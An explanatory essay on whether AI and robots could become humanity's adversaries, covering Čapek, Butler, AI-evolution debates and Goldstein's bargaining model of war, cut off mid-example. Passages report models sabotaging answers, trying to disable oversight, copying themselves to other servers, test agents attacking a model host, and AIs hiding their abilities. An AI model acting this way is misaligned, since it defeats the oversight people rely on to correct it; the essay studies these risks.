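# War between humans and robots: whether machines could become adversaries, and how people could keep up with them or depend on them less

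## What a war between humans and robots would mean

In a war between humans and robots, machines would stop being tools and fight humanity for goals of their own. The idea has been common in fiction since the 1920s, when a Czech play introduced both the word "robot" and the story of a robot revolt. In recent decades, some philosophers and computer scientists have come to treat a version of it as a real risk from artificial intelligence (AI), though most of the machines they have in mind have no bodies, and the disaster they describe may involve no fighting. People who take the prospect seriously tend either to hold that humans must make themselves more powerful and adaptable than machines, or to prefer finding ways of getting things done that rely less on machines acting alone.

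A robot is a machine with a body that senses its surroundings and acts on them. Examples include a vacuum cleaner that steers round furniture and the arm that welds car doors, which has next to no intelligence. An autonomous machine, which can be a robot or just a program, chooses its own steps towards a goal without a person approving each one. Autonomy comes in degrees. The vacuum cleaner picks its route, but its owner decides when and where it cleans. An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal over many steps using tools such as a browser or a computer. An agent asked to repair a piece of software, for example, works out which files to open and change. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can stand in for human labour across most of the economy, and superintelligence means AI that far exceeds people in virtually every field of thought. Neither requires a body, so an AGI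 could run entirely on rented servers.

An adversary acts strategically against another party's interests, adjusting its actions to what the other side is likely to do. It does not need to feel hatred or be conscious. A chess program is an adversary within the game, but a runaway lorry is not, however many people it kills, because it would roll the same way whether or not anyone was trying to stop it. A rough test for a machine that does harm is whether it would have acted differently if it had detected that people were about to switch it off.

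### Four situations that share a name

Much of what newspapers call robot war is people fighting people with robots, such as the armed drones and ground robots used in Ukraine today. Campaigners such as Human Rights Watch use "killer robots" to mean lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person deciding on each one. A government still makes the decision to go to war, so the obvious remedies are treaties and the laws of war.

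Machines also kill people through malfunction or bad design. In January 1979 Robert Williams, a worker at a Ford casting plant in Flat Rock, Michigan, climbed into a storage rack, and the arm of a robotic retrieval machine struck and killed him. The arm would have made the same movement if the rack had been empty. Better guards, sensors and liability law deal with accidents like this, and developing them doesn't require a theory of the machine's aims.

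A human-robot war in the strict sense is large-scale, sustained violence between people and machines that pursue their own goals. No such war has happened. Guards and treaties would do little against it, because a machine that plans can look for a way around a guard and is not a party to any treaty.

People might also fight each other over whether to build such machines. Hugo de Garis, a computer scientist who later directed the China-Brain Project at Xiamen University, made an early version of this prediction in *The 21st. Century Artilect* (1990). "Artilect" is his contraction of "artificial intellect", a machine with mental capacities trillions of trillions of times above the human level. In *The Artilect War* he divides humanity into Cosmists, who want to build artilects, Terrans, who want to prevent it, and Cyborgs, who want to become artilects by adding components to their own brains.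 He told Vice that if engineers could store one bit on every atom in a grain of sand and switch each bit a trillion times a second, the grain would have perhaps a billion times the computing power of a human brain. In his view, a baby with that grain added to its brain would no longer be human.

De Garis's essay *Building Gods or Building Our Potential Exterminators?* describes how the war would start. Terrans think that artilects might one day exterminate humanity as a pest. If the Cosmists insist on building them anyway, the Terrans will eventually try to kill the Cosmists to save the species, and the Cosmists, expecting this, will prepare to defend themselves. De Garis extrapolates from the roughly 200 million people who died for political reasons in the 20th century to estimate that a war late in the 21st would kill billions.

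The predicted death toll is the weakest part of De Garis's argument. Nuclear arsenals able to kill hundreds of millions have existed for decades, and no war since 1945 has come near that figure, so stronger weapons do not by themselves produce more deaths. His argument also depends on the claim that fear of extinction would break the restraint that nuclear deterrence has so far produced. The rest of the scenario is harder to dismiss, because the machines need not be hostile or even exist, as long as many people believe they soon will.

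### Čapek's play

The popular picture of robot war goes back to Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*, written in 1920 and published in English in 1923. Čapek credited his brother Josef with coining "robot" from the Czech *robota*, the forced labour that serfs did on their masters' lands. The play's robots are made of synthetic living matter rather than metal. A factory on a remote island grows their parts, leaves out everything a worker does not need, and sells the robots around the world as the cheapest labour available.

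The plot includes versions of all four situations. Workmen in America revolt and smash the robots, and other people give the robots firearms to use against the rebels. Governments then turn robots into soldiers. In the second act, a newspaper reports that robot troops have killed more than 700,000 citizens in occupied territory. Helena, the general manager's wife, thinks their commander ordered the killings. Individual robots also have fits in which they break things and foam at the mouth. The factory regards these fits as defects and has a standing order to grind up any robot that has one.

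After one such fit, Radius, a robot who works in the library, tells Helena that he wants to be master over people. Dr Gall, who heads the factory's physiological department, then examines him. Gall pricks his hand, tells him that he will go to the grinding mill, watches his pupils and listens to his heart. He concludes that this was no ordinary fit, but cannot tell whether it was stubbornness, anger or revolt. The factory's procedure for broken robots doesn't cover a robot with ambitions, and Gall lets him go at Helena's request.

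Gall himself had secretly changed the formula because Helena wanted the robots to be more like people. He altered only a few hundred, but they are enough to provide leaders for a revolt, and by then robots carry weapons and far outnumber people. They kill everyone on earth except Alquist, a builder, whom they spare because he works with his hands. The robots then face extinction themselves, because the best of them last about twenty years, none can reproduce, Helena has burned the formula, and the scientists who might have reconstructed it are dead. The play offers hope only in its epilogue, when two humanised robots fall in love.

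In *R.U.R.*, Čapek gives people much of the blame. Universities petition for limits on robot production, but the shareholders refuse. Governments want more robots for their armies. The character Gall explains that nobody dares to propose a halt because having robots do the work is so convenient. When critics in London concentrated on the robots, Čapek replied that he "was much more interested in men than in Robots", according to *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*, Seton Hill University's guide to the play.

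### Harm without hatred, and without bodies

Radius, a robot in Karel Čapek's play R.U.R., wants to rule people, but researchers who worry about AI more often describe a machine that pursues some other goal and harms people as a by-product. In 2003 the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known example, a superintelligence whose only goal is to make paperclips. It isn't hostile to people, but it turns ever more of the earth into paperclip factories and stops anyone from switching it off, because it can't make paperclips while it is off. The example illustrates a general claim called instrumental convergence, which is that almost any goal is easier to reach with more power, more resources and continued operation.

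A war between humans and robots might end humanity with hardly a battle, unlike the siege in the third act of Čapek's play. Long wars happen between sides that can hurt each other. A system that expected to lose an open fight now but win one easily later would have reason to behave well until resistance no longer mattered. This scenario requires a machine that plans extremely well and has a goal its makers neither intended nor noticed. It is still disputed whether both would occur together in a system that people had trained, tested and corrected for years.

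A hostile AI system would not need robots to carry out its plans, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord argues in *The Precipice* (2020), his book on threats to humanity's survival. Even if it could produce only words, pictures and sounds, it could use them to entice or coerce enough people to act for it. Ord points to Hitler, Stalin and Genghis Khan, who won power by persuading millions of others to fight for them rather than by personal strength.

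The comparison holds for taking power but is weaker for what comes after. Those rulers depended on their followers to the end, and an AI system with no machines of its own would depend on people for electricity, chips and repairs. If it killed them off, it would be like Čapek's robots, victorious but unable to replace its parts. The number and abilities of the world's robots are therefore a rough measure of how far machines could manage without people, but a poor guide to how soon a program might become dangerous.

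### The robots that exist

Factories worldwide had 5 million industrial robots in operation in 2025, 9 per cent more than the year before, according to *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, a September 2026 release from the International Federation of Robotics, the industry's trade body. That is about one for every 1,600 people. Manufacturers installed more than 600,000 during the year, 59 per cent of them in China, and the federation forecasts 806,000 installations in 2029. A typical industrial robot is an arm that repeats a programmed movement in a workspace that engineers have arranged around it. If parts arrive in the wrong place, or the product changes, a person often has to step in, although better machine vision and easier programming are letting the arms do more. Separately, the International Federation of Robotics (2026) counted almost 250,000 professional service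 robots shipped in 2025. The largest group, 117,000, moved goods.

Humanoids, the robots closest to Čapek's, are much rarer, and estimates for 2025 vary widely. The federation counted about 7,000 sold for industrial and professional service use, according to The Straits Times' *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide*. The market research firm Omdia counted more than 13,000 shipped (Fortune, 2026). Interact Analysis, another research firm, put production above 20,000, according to Inside Logistics' *Humanoid robot production surges in 2025 but real-world deployment remains limited*. The figures differ partly because the federation leaves out consumer and military humanoids, and because some of the robots produced may not yet have been sold.

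All the trackers show steep growth since. Counterpoint Research (2026) counted more than 22,000 humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026, nearly four times as many as a year earlier. Smart Analytics Global counted about 19,100, according to WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026). Counterpoint's newest count, published in December in the Russian business daily Vedomosti's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026), is over 16,000 for the third quarter and more than 38,000 for the first nine months. That is still less than one per cent of the number of industrial robots at work.

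Few of these humanoids do a job that a person would otherwise do. By Counterpoint's count, more than 60 per cent of first-half shipments went to entertainment, research and the production of training data, 13 per cent to manufacturing and 5 per cent to warehouses. IDC (2026) had earlier estimated that over 85 per cent of deployments were in performances, education, data collection and guided tours. Smart Analytics Global puts industrial and commercial uses above 70 per cent, but that figure may well include robots that shopping centres hire to dance. The federation's secretary general told Reuters that carmakers, who were among the first to try humanoids, run pilots with single-digit or sometimes double-digit numbers of them in a plant.

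It is harder to establish how much humanoid robots do unaided than how many there are. Under the federation's definition, a humanoid must look human and operate autonomously in an environment designed for people, though it need not have legs. Yet Interact Analysis finds that autonomous, commercially viable deployments remain limited. Inside Logistics reports that about 10 per cent of 2025's humanoids were in real-world use, but a heading in Interact Analysis's own release gives 10 per cent as the growth in such use, so the exact figure deserves little weight. The clearest cases of regular work involve a narrow range of tasks. Humanoids from the Chinese company Galbot have moved from trials to daily operation in pharmacies, and those from AGIBOT, the largest maker, work in groups on production lines for electronics and car parts. Robots also run and box at public games in China, but these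 events do not show how much help people gave. All these uses fall far short of machines running an economy alone, including its mines, power stations and chip factories.

That could change, though forecasters disagree widely about how fast. IDC expects annual shipments of just over 510,000 humanoids in 2030, while Bank of America expects 1.2 million. In *Humanoid Robots Vision and Reality*, the International Federation of Robotics doubts that households will adopt humanoids in large numbers in the near or medium term.

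### Three claims in dispute

Ord's argument that machines could become adversaries requires a reason why a machine would acquire goals that conflict with people's and pursue them strategically. It does not require robots, so it does not depend on these numbers. To conclude that a war would follow, one also needs a reason why the two sides would fight rather than come to terms.

Someone could accept all that and still reject the claim that humans must become more powerful and adaptive than machines. A crane is stronger than its driver but is still a tool. The claim is persuasive only if people must outmatch a machine to control it. Acting on it is practical only if people can improve about as fast as engineers improve machines, whether by training or by altering their bodies and brains, as de Garis's Cyborgs would.

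The remaining claim is that people could reach their goals by other means and so depend less on autonomous machines. In Čapek's play, the universities ask for something like this without success, because the robots are cheap and everybody who buys them wants more. Anyone who proposes a substitute therefore has to show that it is safer and that it does the work well enough for people to choose it.

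## Samuel Butler's call to destroy the machines, 1863–1872

On 13 June 1863 the *Press*, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed a letter titled *Darwin Among the Machines* and signed "Cellarius". The writer was Samuel Butler, a young English sheep farmer who later became a novelist. Charles Darwin had published *On the Origin of Species* less than four years before, and Butler applied its account of descent to machines. He concluded that people were creating their own successors and should immediately declare "war to the death" on every machine. Butler rewrote the letter twice, and it grew into three chapters of *Erewhon* (1872), his satirical novel about a country that has done roughly what he proposed.

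Butler wrote more than half a century before Čapek. His machines become dominant without attacking anyone, because people keep improving them and cannot do without them.

### How a servant becomes a master

Butler begins with the lever, which he treats as the ancestor of all machines, and compares it with the engines of the *Great Eastern*, the largest steamship of the time. He describes the watch as a descendant of the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century and suggests that it may one day drive clocks to extinction. He writes in *Darwin Among the Machines* that usefulness to people has shaped machines as natural selection shapes animals and plants.

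In *Erewhon* Butler gives the argument to a professor of "hypothetics", the study of impossible situations. The professor's treatise, *The Book of the Machines*, is mainly about how fast machines develop. He asks readers to suppose that conscious beings have existed for twenty million years, and then to consider how far machines have advanced in the last thousand. He admits that even the most advanced existing machines are harmless, but he fears how quickly they are changing into something else. He doubts that people could keep pace. He thinks it improbable that children will some day learn the differential calculus from their nurses as they now learn to speak, and he would not trust the moral sense of any machine to make up the difference.

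However powerful machines become, they are only tools unless they have something like aims. The professor argues that they might. Consciousness once arose on a planet that had been a ball of hot rock, he says, so nobody can rule out a new kind of mind. He adds that purposeful behaviour may not need a mind. His example is a potato in a dark cellar, which grows shoots along the floor and up the wall towards the window. If a potato can further its own interests without a brain, a machine might do so without wanting anything.

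The professor in *Erewhon* also answers the objection that steam engines, unlike potatoes, do not reproduce. He compares them to red clover, which cannot set seed unless a bumblebee carries its pollen, yet nobody concludes that clover has no reproductive system. He argues that people do for machines what the bee does for clover, and that they feed them too. A plough is powered by the food the ploughman and his horse eat, but a steam engine burns its own fuel, which many miners, stokers and coal merchants work to supply.

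In his 1863 letter, Butler took comfort in the machines' need for people to build and repair them. He wrote that they would therefore treat people well, much as farmers look after their animals, and that they would fare very badly if humanity died out. This protection lasts only until machines can reproduce without help. Butler thought that day was remote but saw people working towards it, since a machine that builds machines is worth money.

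The professor's best argument is that a manufacturer who keeps inferior machines loses to one who buys better ones, so each purchase makes sense for the buyer even if all the purchases together are a disaster. Meanwhile the population grows to a size that only steam can feed. He reckons that if every machine and all knowledge of mechanics vanished overnight, nearly everybody would be dead within six weeks. In his words, "the servant glides by imperceptible approaches into the master", without anyone ever deciding to hand over power.

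The last step of Butler's argument does not follow as it stands, because people can depend on something without being ruled by it, as they do on wheat. Dependence does make a takeover hard to reverse, and studies of doctors who work with AI give evidence that skills can fade when machines take over a task. But a master has to make choices, and no machine of 1872 made any. Autonomous machines do choose their own steps, so this objection is weaker now than when Butler wrote.

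Butler's professor also knows people who accept the whole forecast and don't mind it. They expect to live like well-kept horses and dogs, better fed than before, and predict that the change will come too gradually for people and machines to clash. He replies that he would lose all self-respect if he believed that anything could surpass his race, which doesn't show that they are wrong. His case for destroying the machines ultimately rests on human dignity, and it gives little reason to join him to a reader who cares only about comfort and safety.

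### What the Erewhonians destroyed

The narrator of *Erewhon* is an English traveller who crosses a mountain range into an unknown country and gets into trouble for carrying a watch. In a museum he finds the remains of old machines, including steam engines, and learns that Erewhon's engineers were once ahead of Europe's. Then a professor published a treatise against machines and won the country over.

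The professor accepted that people could not live without any machines, so he asked his compatriots to destroy only the improvements of the previous 300 years, though he would have liked to go back another 200. According to Butler, the Erewhonians argued for several years, largely over a type of mangle popular with washerwomen, and settled on 271 years, which narrowly banned the mangle. The law also forbade all further inventions and treated an inventor as a person with typhus, a serious offence in Erewhon, where illness is a crime.

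A civil war between "machinists" and "anti-machinists" then reportedly killed half the population. The anti-machinists won, but they used every known improvement in weaponry, and the war produced several new weapons. Afterwards they wrecked the complicated machines, burned the books on mechanics and wiped out the opposition. The fighting was between people, as in the war de Garis later predicted.

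By the time the traveller arrives, the quarrel is so old that scholars collect machine parts as English antiquarians collect flint arrowheads. He regards the whole affair as folly, calls the professor's reasoning "unreasoning", and describes the Erewhonians as a meek people who will sacrifice common sense to logic whenever a learned man asks them to. Butler makes the same joke with the bargaining over the mangle, which reduces a principle supposedly about the survival of humanity to an arbitrary number of years.

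It is unclear how much of the argument Butler believed. Reviewers took the chapters for a parody of Darwin, but he denied this in the preface to the second edition and said he had the deepest admiration for Darwin. He suggested that he had meant to illustrate the "specious misuse of analogy" and had another book in mind, which he declined to name. Some of the professor's comparisons do look deliberately bad, such as his claim that a hen's eggshell is a machine because it holds an egg just as an egg-cup does. In the 1863 letter, Butler uses a different trick to turn an objection into evidence for his view. He writes that if anyone objects that people cannot destroy all their machines, this proves they are already slaves. The point about competing manufacturers is stronger, because it does not depend on machines resembling animals.

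### The machinate mammal

Only one writer in Erewhon makes a serious attempt to answer the professor. He says that machines are limbs people keep outside their bodies, and he calls man a "machinate mammal". A spade lengthens the forearm, a notebook holds part of its owner's memory, an umbrella is an organ for wet weather, and a railway train is a foot that 500 people can own together. On this view, tools make a person more powerful and are not his rivals. Butler had tried out a different view of machines in a second newspaper article soon after his first, and he used it for part of *Erewhon*.

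The writer argues that because money buys mechanical limbs, the rich are more highly developed organisms than the poor. The Erewhonians rank people by horse-power, and the traveller's host, an embezzler in excellent social standing, is rated at 500,000 horse-power or more. The one serious danger the writer sees is that machines might make people's powers so equal, and competition so mild, that people with weak bodies would go unnoticed and pass their weakness on to their descendants. In the end the body might shrink to a useless remnant, and a man would be nothing but soul and mechanism.

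The biologists Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg have proposed something similar in recent years. They argue that humans and AI might one day function as a single "evolutionary individual", in the way that two kinds of microbe merged long ago to form complex cells, according to the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence*. The idea is speculative, and a merger would not by itself settle which partner was in charge. Kevin Warwick, a British engineer, forecasts a machine takeover much as the professor does, but draws the opposite conclusion, that people should join themselves to machines.

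Butler thus presented all three claims that still divide people. The professor holds that machines will overtake humanity and that people should therefore live with fewer of them, while his opponent holds that people become stronger by adding machines to themselves. Both accept that human life and machinery have grown together, but they disagree about whether a machine is part of the person who uses it. A spade is easy to see as part of its user because it does nothing until somebody picks it up, but it is much harder to see an AI agent that way when it works while its owner sleeps.

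### Does selection make machines selfish?

Butler's analogy with evolution has been revived. In 1970 the biologist Richard Lewontin set out the only three conditions that natural selection needs. Individuals must differ, they must pass on their differences, and some variants must leave more copies than others. None of these conditions requires living tissue. AI systems differ from one another, developers reuse the methods, code and instructions of old systems in new ones, and they copy successful systems more.

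Dan Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that AI will meet these conditions and that the results will be bad for people. Companies and armed forces that hand more work and decisions to AI will tend to beat competitors that hold back. The systems that spread will be the ones that are good at gaining influence, whether or not anyone designed them to be. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which he wrote with Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside, restates the argument and uses "selfish" for any trait that expands the influence of AIs at people's expense. A system that helps engineers build a smarter successor that is harder to understand is selfish in this sense, because people lose some of their control, even if the system isn't seeking its own advantage.

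The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?* (2025), accept that AI systems evolve but deny that this makes them selfish. They argue that evolution becomes less Darwinian as intelligent agents steer it more. Wolves evolved under blind selection, whereas dogs evolved under breeders who wanted docile animals and did not breed from the ones that bit. AI developers also choose which systems to copy, and their customers want obedient ones, so even a fiercely competitive market need not favour selfish traits. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that the danger would be grave if very capable systems ever "went feral", reproducing without human supervision.

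The professor in *Erewhon* had already considered this reply. He reports the view that a machine which stops serving its owner is doomed to extinction, so machines must always remain servants. He grants the premise but answers that useful servants become indispensable. His answer also works against Boudry and Friederich, at least in part. Breeding for docility gives good reason to doubt that machines will become aggressive, but people will still come to depend on them, since people stop supervising machines that are docile and reliable. Some of the disagreement is therefore about the word "selfish". Hendrycks's definition covers harmless systems to which people hand over too much control, while the domestication argument is about systems that seize it.

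Lewontin's conditions alone are not enough for either side to show whether AI will become grasping. Hendrycks's argument also requires grasping systems to out-reproduce obedient ones, which will happen only if the people choosing between them don't notice the difference or would lose too much by acting on it. Boudry and Friederich's argument depends on breeders who control reproduction, want docility and can recognise it.

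Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry take a position between them in *Evolvable AI* (2026). They separate "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in open environments. They think AI research is moving towards ecosystem scenarios. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* (2026), Boudry quotes their objections to the comparison with domestic animals and answers each one.

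Müller and his co-authors object that farmers bred animals and crops for traits such as fur colour, the taste of milk and the size of corn stalks, none of which affected how easily people could control the breed. Developers breed AI for intelligence, the advantage that lets people control other species. Boudry replies that chess programs have been far better than any grandmaster for years without becoming unruly. This is good evidence that skill alone does not produce ambition, but weaker evidence about AI agents. A chess program can only choose among legal moves, while an agent with a browser and a bank account has many more ways to go wrong.

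Another objection is that nobody controls the breeding. Anyone can copy and modify a freely available model, and some users will select models that evade filters or break into computers. Boudry answers that dogs and medieval crops also had thousands of uncoordinated breeders, whose varied tastes produced many different types rather than one dangerous one. On this view, a criminal who breeds a malicious program is a human villain with a tool. This answer distinguishes human misuse from a hostile machine, but it is only partly reassuring, since a program that a criminal has selected for escaping control could go on escaping after he has lost interest in it.

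*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, October 2026) bears on how well breeders get what they want. It describes an experiment in which populations of twenty AI agents answered arithmetic questions for 25 rounds. All the agents ran on the same language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and differed only in their written instructions. Each started with 1,000 units of play money and earned 100 for every answer. An agent that went bankrupt was replaced by a new one, whose instructions were a slightly altered copy of those of one of the five most profitable survivors. The agents had no memory and never learned the rules of payment.

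In one market, where a wrong answer cost 500 units, the share of correct answers rose from 37 to 94 per cent. In another, wrong answers cost nothing, but agents paid one unit for every token (a word or part of a word) they wrote. They ended up writing about half as much, and their accuracy fell from 37 to 10 per cent because the model does arithmetic badly when it does not write out its working. By the end, the surviving instructions included lines such as "Silence is mandatory". In a comparison group, where the researchers removed agents at random, accuracy drifted upwards, so the random rewriting of instructions does not explain the drop in accuracy.

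People wrote the rules of the market in this experiment, which makes it a breeder scenario in most respects. Nobody selected for wrong answers, yet the market produced agents that gave them, which no sensible breeder would want. This weakens the assumption that human selection reliably yields what humans want. It gives little support to the idea that selection yields machines that seek power, since the evolved agents were merely useless. The result also depended on a market that paid in full for wrong answers. Most customers would notice a calculator that was wrong nine times out of ten, though Pilgrim and colleagues observe that nobody checks or can check some kinds of work.

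In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) also put the most emphasis on checking. Breeders can judge a complex AI system only by its behaviour, and behavioural tests tend to miss rare, catastrophic failures. A system that deceives its testers would pass as docile. Boudry thinks it is too early to attribute deception to current language models, because they learned from human writing and will continue a story about a treacherous machine in the expected way. He adds that laboratories retrain models that behave badly, so deception lowers a system's chances of being copied. But laboratories can retrain a model for deception only if someone has caught it.

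None of this yet involves AI that reproduces by itself. Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, and others in which they exploited weaknesses in host computers to make unauthorised copies. They acknowledge that this ability did not evolve, but it would allow evolution outside human control to start. Attempts to stop that evolution could then make matters worse, because any measure that destroys most of the copies leaves the ones best at avoiding it, just as antibiotics leave resistant bacteria.

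Boudry expects feral AI to appear eventually, through an accident or malice, but he doesn't expect it to end the world. Computer viruses have been in an arms race with security software for decades without causing a true catastrophe, and parasites rarely exterminate their hosts. He admits one exception, the large mammals that human hunters drove to extinction, but says that feral AIs would face domesticated AIs rather than slow-witted prey. Humans could then be less capable than feral AIs, provided the domesticated AIs stayed loyal and were at least nearly as capable as the feral ones.

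The two camps nearly agree on policy. Müller and his co-authors want the reproduction of AI systems to stay under central human control that is "absolute and complete", according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research in Hungary, and Boudry agrees that governments should probably ban AI agents that replicate in the wild. Such a ban is far narrower than Erewhon's, because people could still use and improve every machine that cannot copy itself. It would still need a boundary, and Rana and Singh (2026) argue in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* that regulators cannot apply the distinction between breeding and open evolution until someone turns it into measurable thresholds. The Erewhonians used a machine's age as their threshold, which was easy to measure but did not show whether a machine such as a mangle was dangerous.

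## Simon Goldstein's model of war between AI and humanity

Even if machines acquire goals that conflict with people's, the two sides might not go to war. Fighting destroys part of what both sides want, so most conflicts end in a deal. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2026), Simon Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, uses a standard model from political science to ask whether people and machines would reach one. He thinks there is a significant chance that they would fail, even if both sides acted rationally.

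Goldstein considers only AGIs that have roughly human-level power, have goals that conflict with people's, and can anticipate what others will do. Much weaker systems would pose little risk, and much stronger ones would have no need to negotiate. He compares the second case to humans stepping on ant-hills, where strategic models do not apply. The AIs would not need a government of their own to go to war. They might begin by going on strike at the companies that employ them, then pool money and raise police forces, or they might fight a guerrilla war inside an existing state.

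### Where conflicting goals would come from

The usual reason to expect a conflict is instrumental convergence, the claim behind Bostrom's example of the paperclip maker. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro set it out in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), arguing that a robot built only to play chess would, without special precautions, resist being switched off, try to copy itself onto other machines and gather resources, because these would help it win more games. He also argued, as did Bostrom in *Superintelligence* (2014), that such a machine would protect its goal from being changed, since a chess robot reprogrammed to play draughts would win no more games of chess.

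The psychologist Steven Pinker and the computer scientist Yann LeCun think such stories are based on confusing intelligence with a lust for power. In *Enlightenment Now* (2018), Pinker argues that intelligence is the ability to find means to an end and does not supply the end. He says people want to dominate one another because natural selection shaped them in competition, and engineers need not build the same urge into a machine. LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador made a similar case in *Scientific American* in 2019. According to *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026), LeCun also holds that machines will stay subservient however intelligent they become, because people set their goals.

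The computer scientist Stuart Russell replied that a robot told to fetch coffee can't do so if it is dead, so it has a reason to stay switched on even without a survival instinct. LeCun answered that this reason disappears once the coffee arrives. He added that people clever enough to build a superintelligent machine would hardly be stupid enough to give it a goal without safeguards.

Russell's reply refutes the claim that a machine would need a survival instinct to resist people, but LeCun is right that the danger depends on the goal. A robot that has to fetch one cup of coffee gains almost nothing from controlling the electricity grid, while a system told to maximise a company's profits could always use more resources. LeCun's confidence in safeguards is less convincing, because developers do not write goals into modern AI systems. They reward behaviour during training, and the system learns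 whatever earned the reward. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) describes an AI that learned to collect apples in a simple game while avoiding monsters, and could pick up shields for protection. When researchers moved it to a version without monsters, it kept collecting shields even though they were now useless.

Some critics object that instrumental convergence proves too much, since it seems to predict that every capable person will try to seize power. A writer replying in the online discussion of *The argument for near term human disempowerment through AI* partly accepts the comparison between people and machines. The writer thinks a sufficiently powerful person might well try to take control of humanity if they cared nothing for anyone else's freedom or welfare and their forces were perfectly united. If the person cared a little, or the forces were less united, the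 writer finds the outcome hard to predict. The same uncertainty applies to machines, whose goals may largely overlap with people's.

Experiments show that current systems can take the steps Omohundro described. Salib and Goldstein cite tests in which versions of Claude and GPT-4 learned that systems with different goals would replace them. Some of the models then slipped deliberate mistakes into their answers, tried to disable their oversight, or tried to copy themselves to another server. In some of these tests, researchers had told the model to pursue its goal at all costs, so the results are weak evidence of how often a system would do this unprompted. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that the agents' main motive seemed to be understanding how the test's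 scorer worked. Such a narrow aim is far from a reason for war, but it can evidently bring machines into conflict with people.

A machine might also attack out of caution. In *War or Peace Between Humanity and Artificial Intelligence*, Totschnig (2023) criticizes writers on AI risk for concentrating on machines that carry out their instructions in disastrous ways. He says they have neglected the possibility that an AGI could come to see people as a threat to its existence and try to eliminate them. In that case, each side's actions depend on what it expects the other to do.

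### The bargaining range

Goldstein takes his model from the political scientist James Fearon, who published it in 1995. In the model, people and AI are dividing a pot of resources worth 1. If they fight, the winner takes whatever survives. If the AI's chance of winning is *p* and war destroys a share *d* of the pot, the AI can expect *p*(1 − *d*) from fighting, and people can expect (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*).

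The AI will accept any peaceful share of at least *p*(1 − *d*). People will let it have up to 1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*), because they would do better to fight than to give up more. Both sides prefer any share between these limits to war. These shares form the bargaining range, whose width is always *d*, the amount that war would waste.

If the AI has an even chance of winning and war destroys a fifth of the pot, each side expects 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 from fighting. Both sides therefore do better than war under any division that gives the AI between 0.4 and 0.6. If the AI's chance of victory is 0.9 instead, the range moves to between 0.72 and 0.92 but stays the same width. A stronger AI gets more of the pot, but its strength alone gives neither side a reason to fight. The model takes the AI's chance of victory, *p*, as given. It does not address whether machines could win, which is the subject of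 RAND's studies of AI-caused extinction and of stopping a rogue AI.

Under these assumptions a peaceful deal always exists, so war looks like a mistake, and political scientists use the model to study why it happens anyway. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) reports a prominent view that rational parties fail to cooperate only when they lack information or cannot make credible threats and promises. Goldstein argues that people and AI would be unusually prone to both problems.

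### When each side expects to win

Each side can act only on its own estimate of *p*. The AI will accept no less than (1 − *d*) times its estimate, and people will concede at most *d* plus (1 − *d*) times their own estimate. So no deal exists once the AI's estimate exceeds the humans' by more than *d*/(1 − *d*). If war destroys a fifth of the pot, that threshold is 0.25.

Suppose war would destroy 0.2 of the pot, and the AI thinks it has a 0.7 chance of winning, while people put its chance at 0.4. The AI demands at least 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 of the pot. People expect 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 from war, so they will concede no more than 0.52. No split satisfies both sides, so they fight, even though the 0.04 gap between them is smaller than the loss from war.

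The prospect of a more destructive war would have prevented fighting in this case. If war destroyed a quarter of the pot, the AI would settle for 0.525 and people would concede up to 0.55. Mistakes also do no harm when both sides underestimate their chances of winning, because each then offers more than it needs to. War requires overconfidence, with the two sides' estimates of their own chances adding up to far more than 1.

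Goldstein gives many reasons why people and AI are likely to misjudge their chances of winning a war. A score on a multiple-choice test can't be converted into a chance of victory, and there has never been a war between people and AI for either side to learn from. The fighting might be over information or parts of the internet rather than land. Biological weapons that kill people would do nothing to software. Developers themselves understand little about how their systems reach decisions, and a system that behaves predictably in tests may use surprising strategies elsewhere.

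All this would make victory hard to predict, but two sides that are equally uncertain can still agree on the odds, so Goldstein needs further reasons for them to disagree. One is that AIs and people may analyse the same evidence differently. He also expects people to be overconfident, because many will go on thinking of AI as a docile servant. He suggests that such people would in effect put their chance of victory at 1, which makes the model difficult to apply to them, though it still gives an answer. People who were sure they would win would concede up to 0.2 of the pot to avoid the losses from fighting, but an AI that gave itself more than a one in four chance would refuse.

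Both sides also have a reason to bluff, since a party that seems stronger can demand more. But an AI may instead gain by seeming weak. Mohseni models a case in which people would stop a highly capable AI if they recognised one. If such AIs are not too common and concealment is easy and hard to detect, all of them hide their abilities, including those that care about people. Concealment would then not be evidence of hostility, but it would lower people's estimate of *p*, making a deal harder to reach.

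*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) points out that bargaining failures of this kind come from strategic incentives rather than a lack of ability, so general progress in AI may not solve them. A more intelligent negotiator still has a reason to bluff, so the other side still has a reason to doubt its claims.

### When one side is growing stronger

Two parties that agree on who is likely to win can still go to war if one of them is gaining strength. They then face a commitment problem, in which both would benefit from a deal but neither can trust the other to keep it.

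In a two-round example, people and the AI bargain in each round over resources worth 1, and the winner of a war in the first round keeps the resources of both rounds. War again destroys a fifth of the resources. The AI's chance of winning is 0.1 in the first round and 0.9 in the second. If people attack in the first round, they have a 0.9 chance of winning the remaining 1.6, so their expected gain is 1.44.

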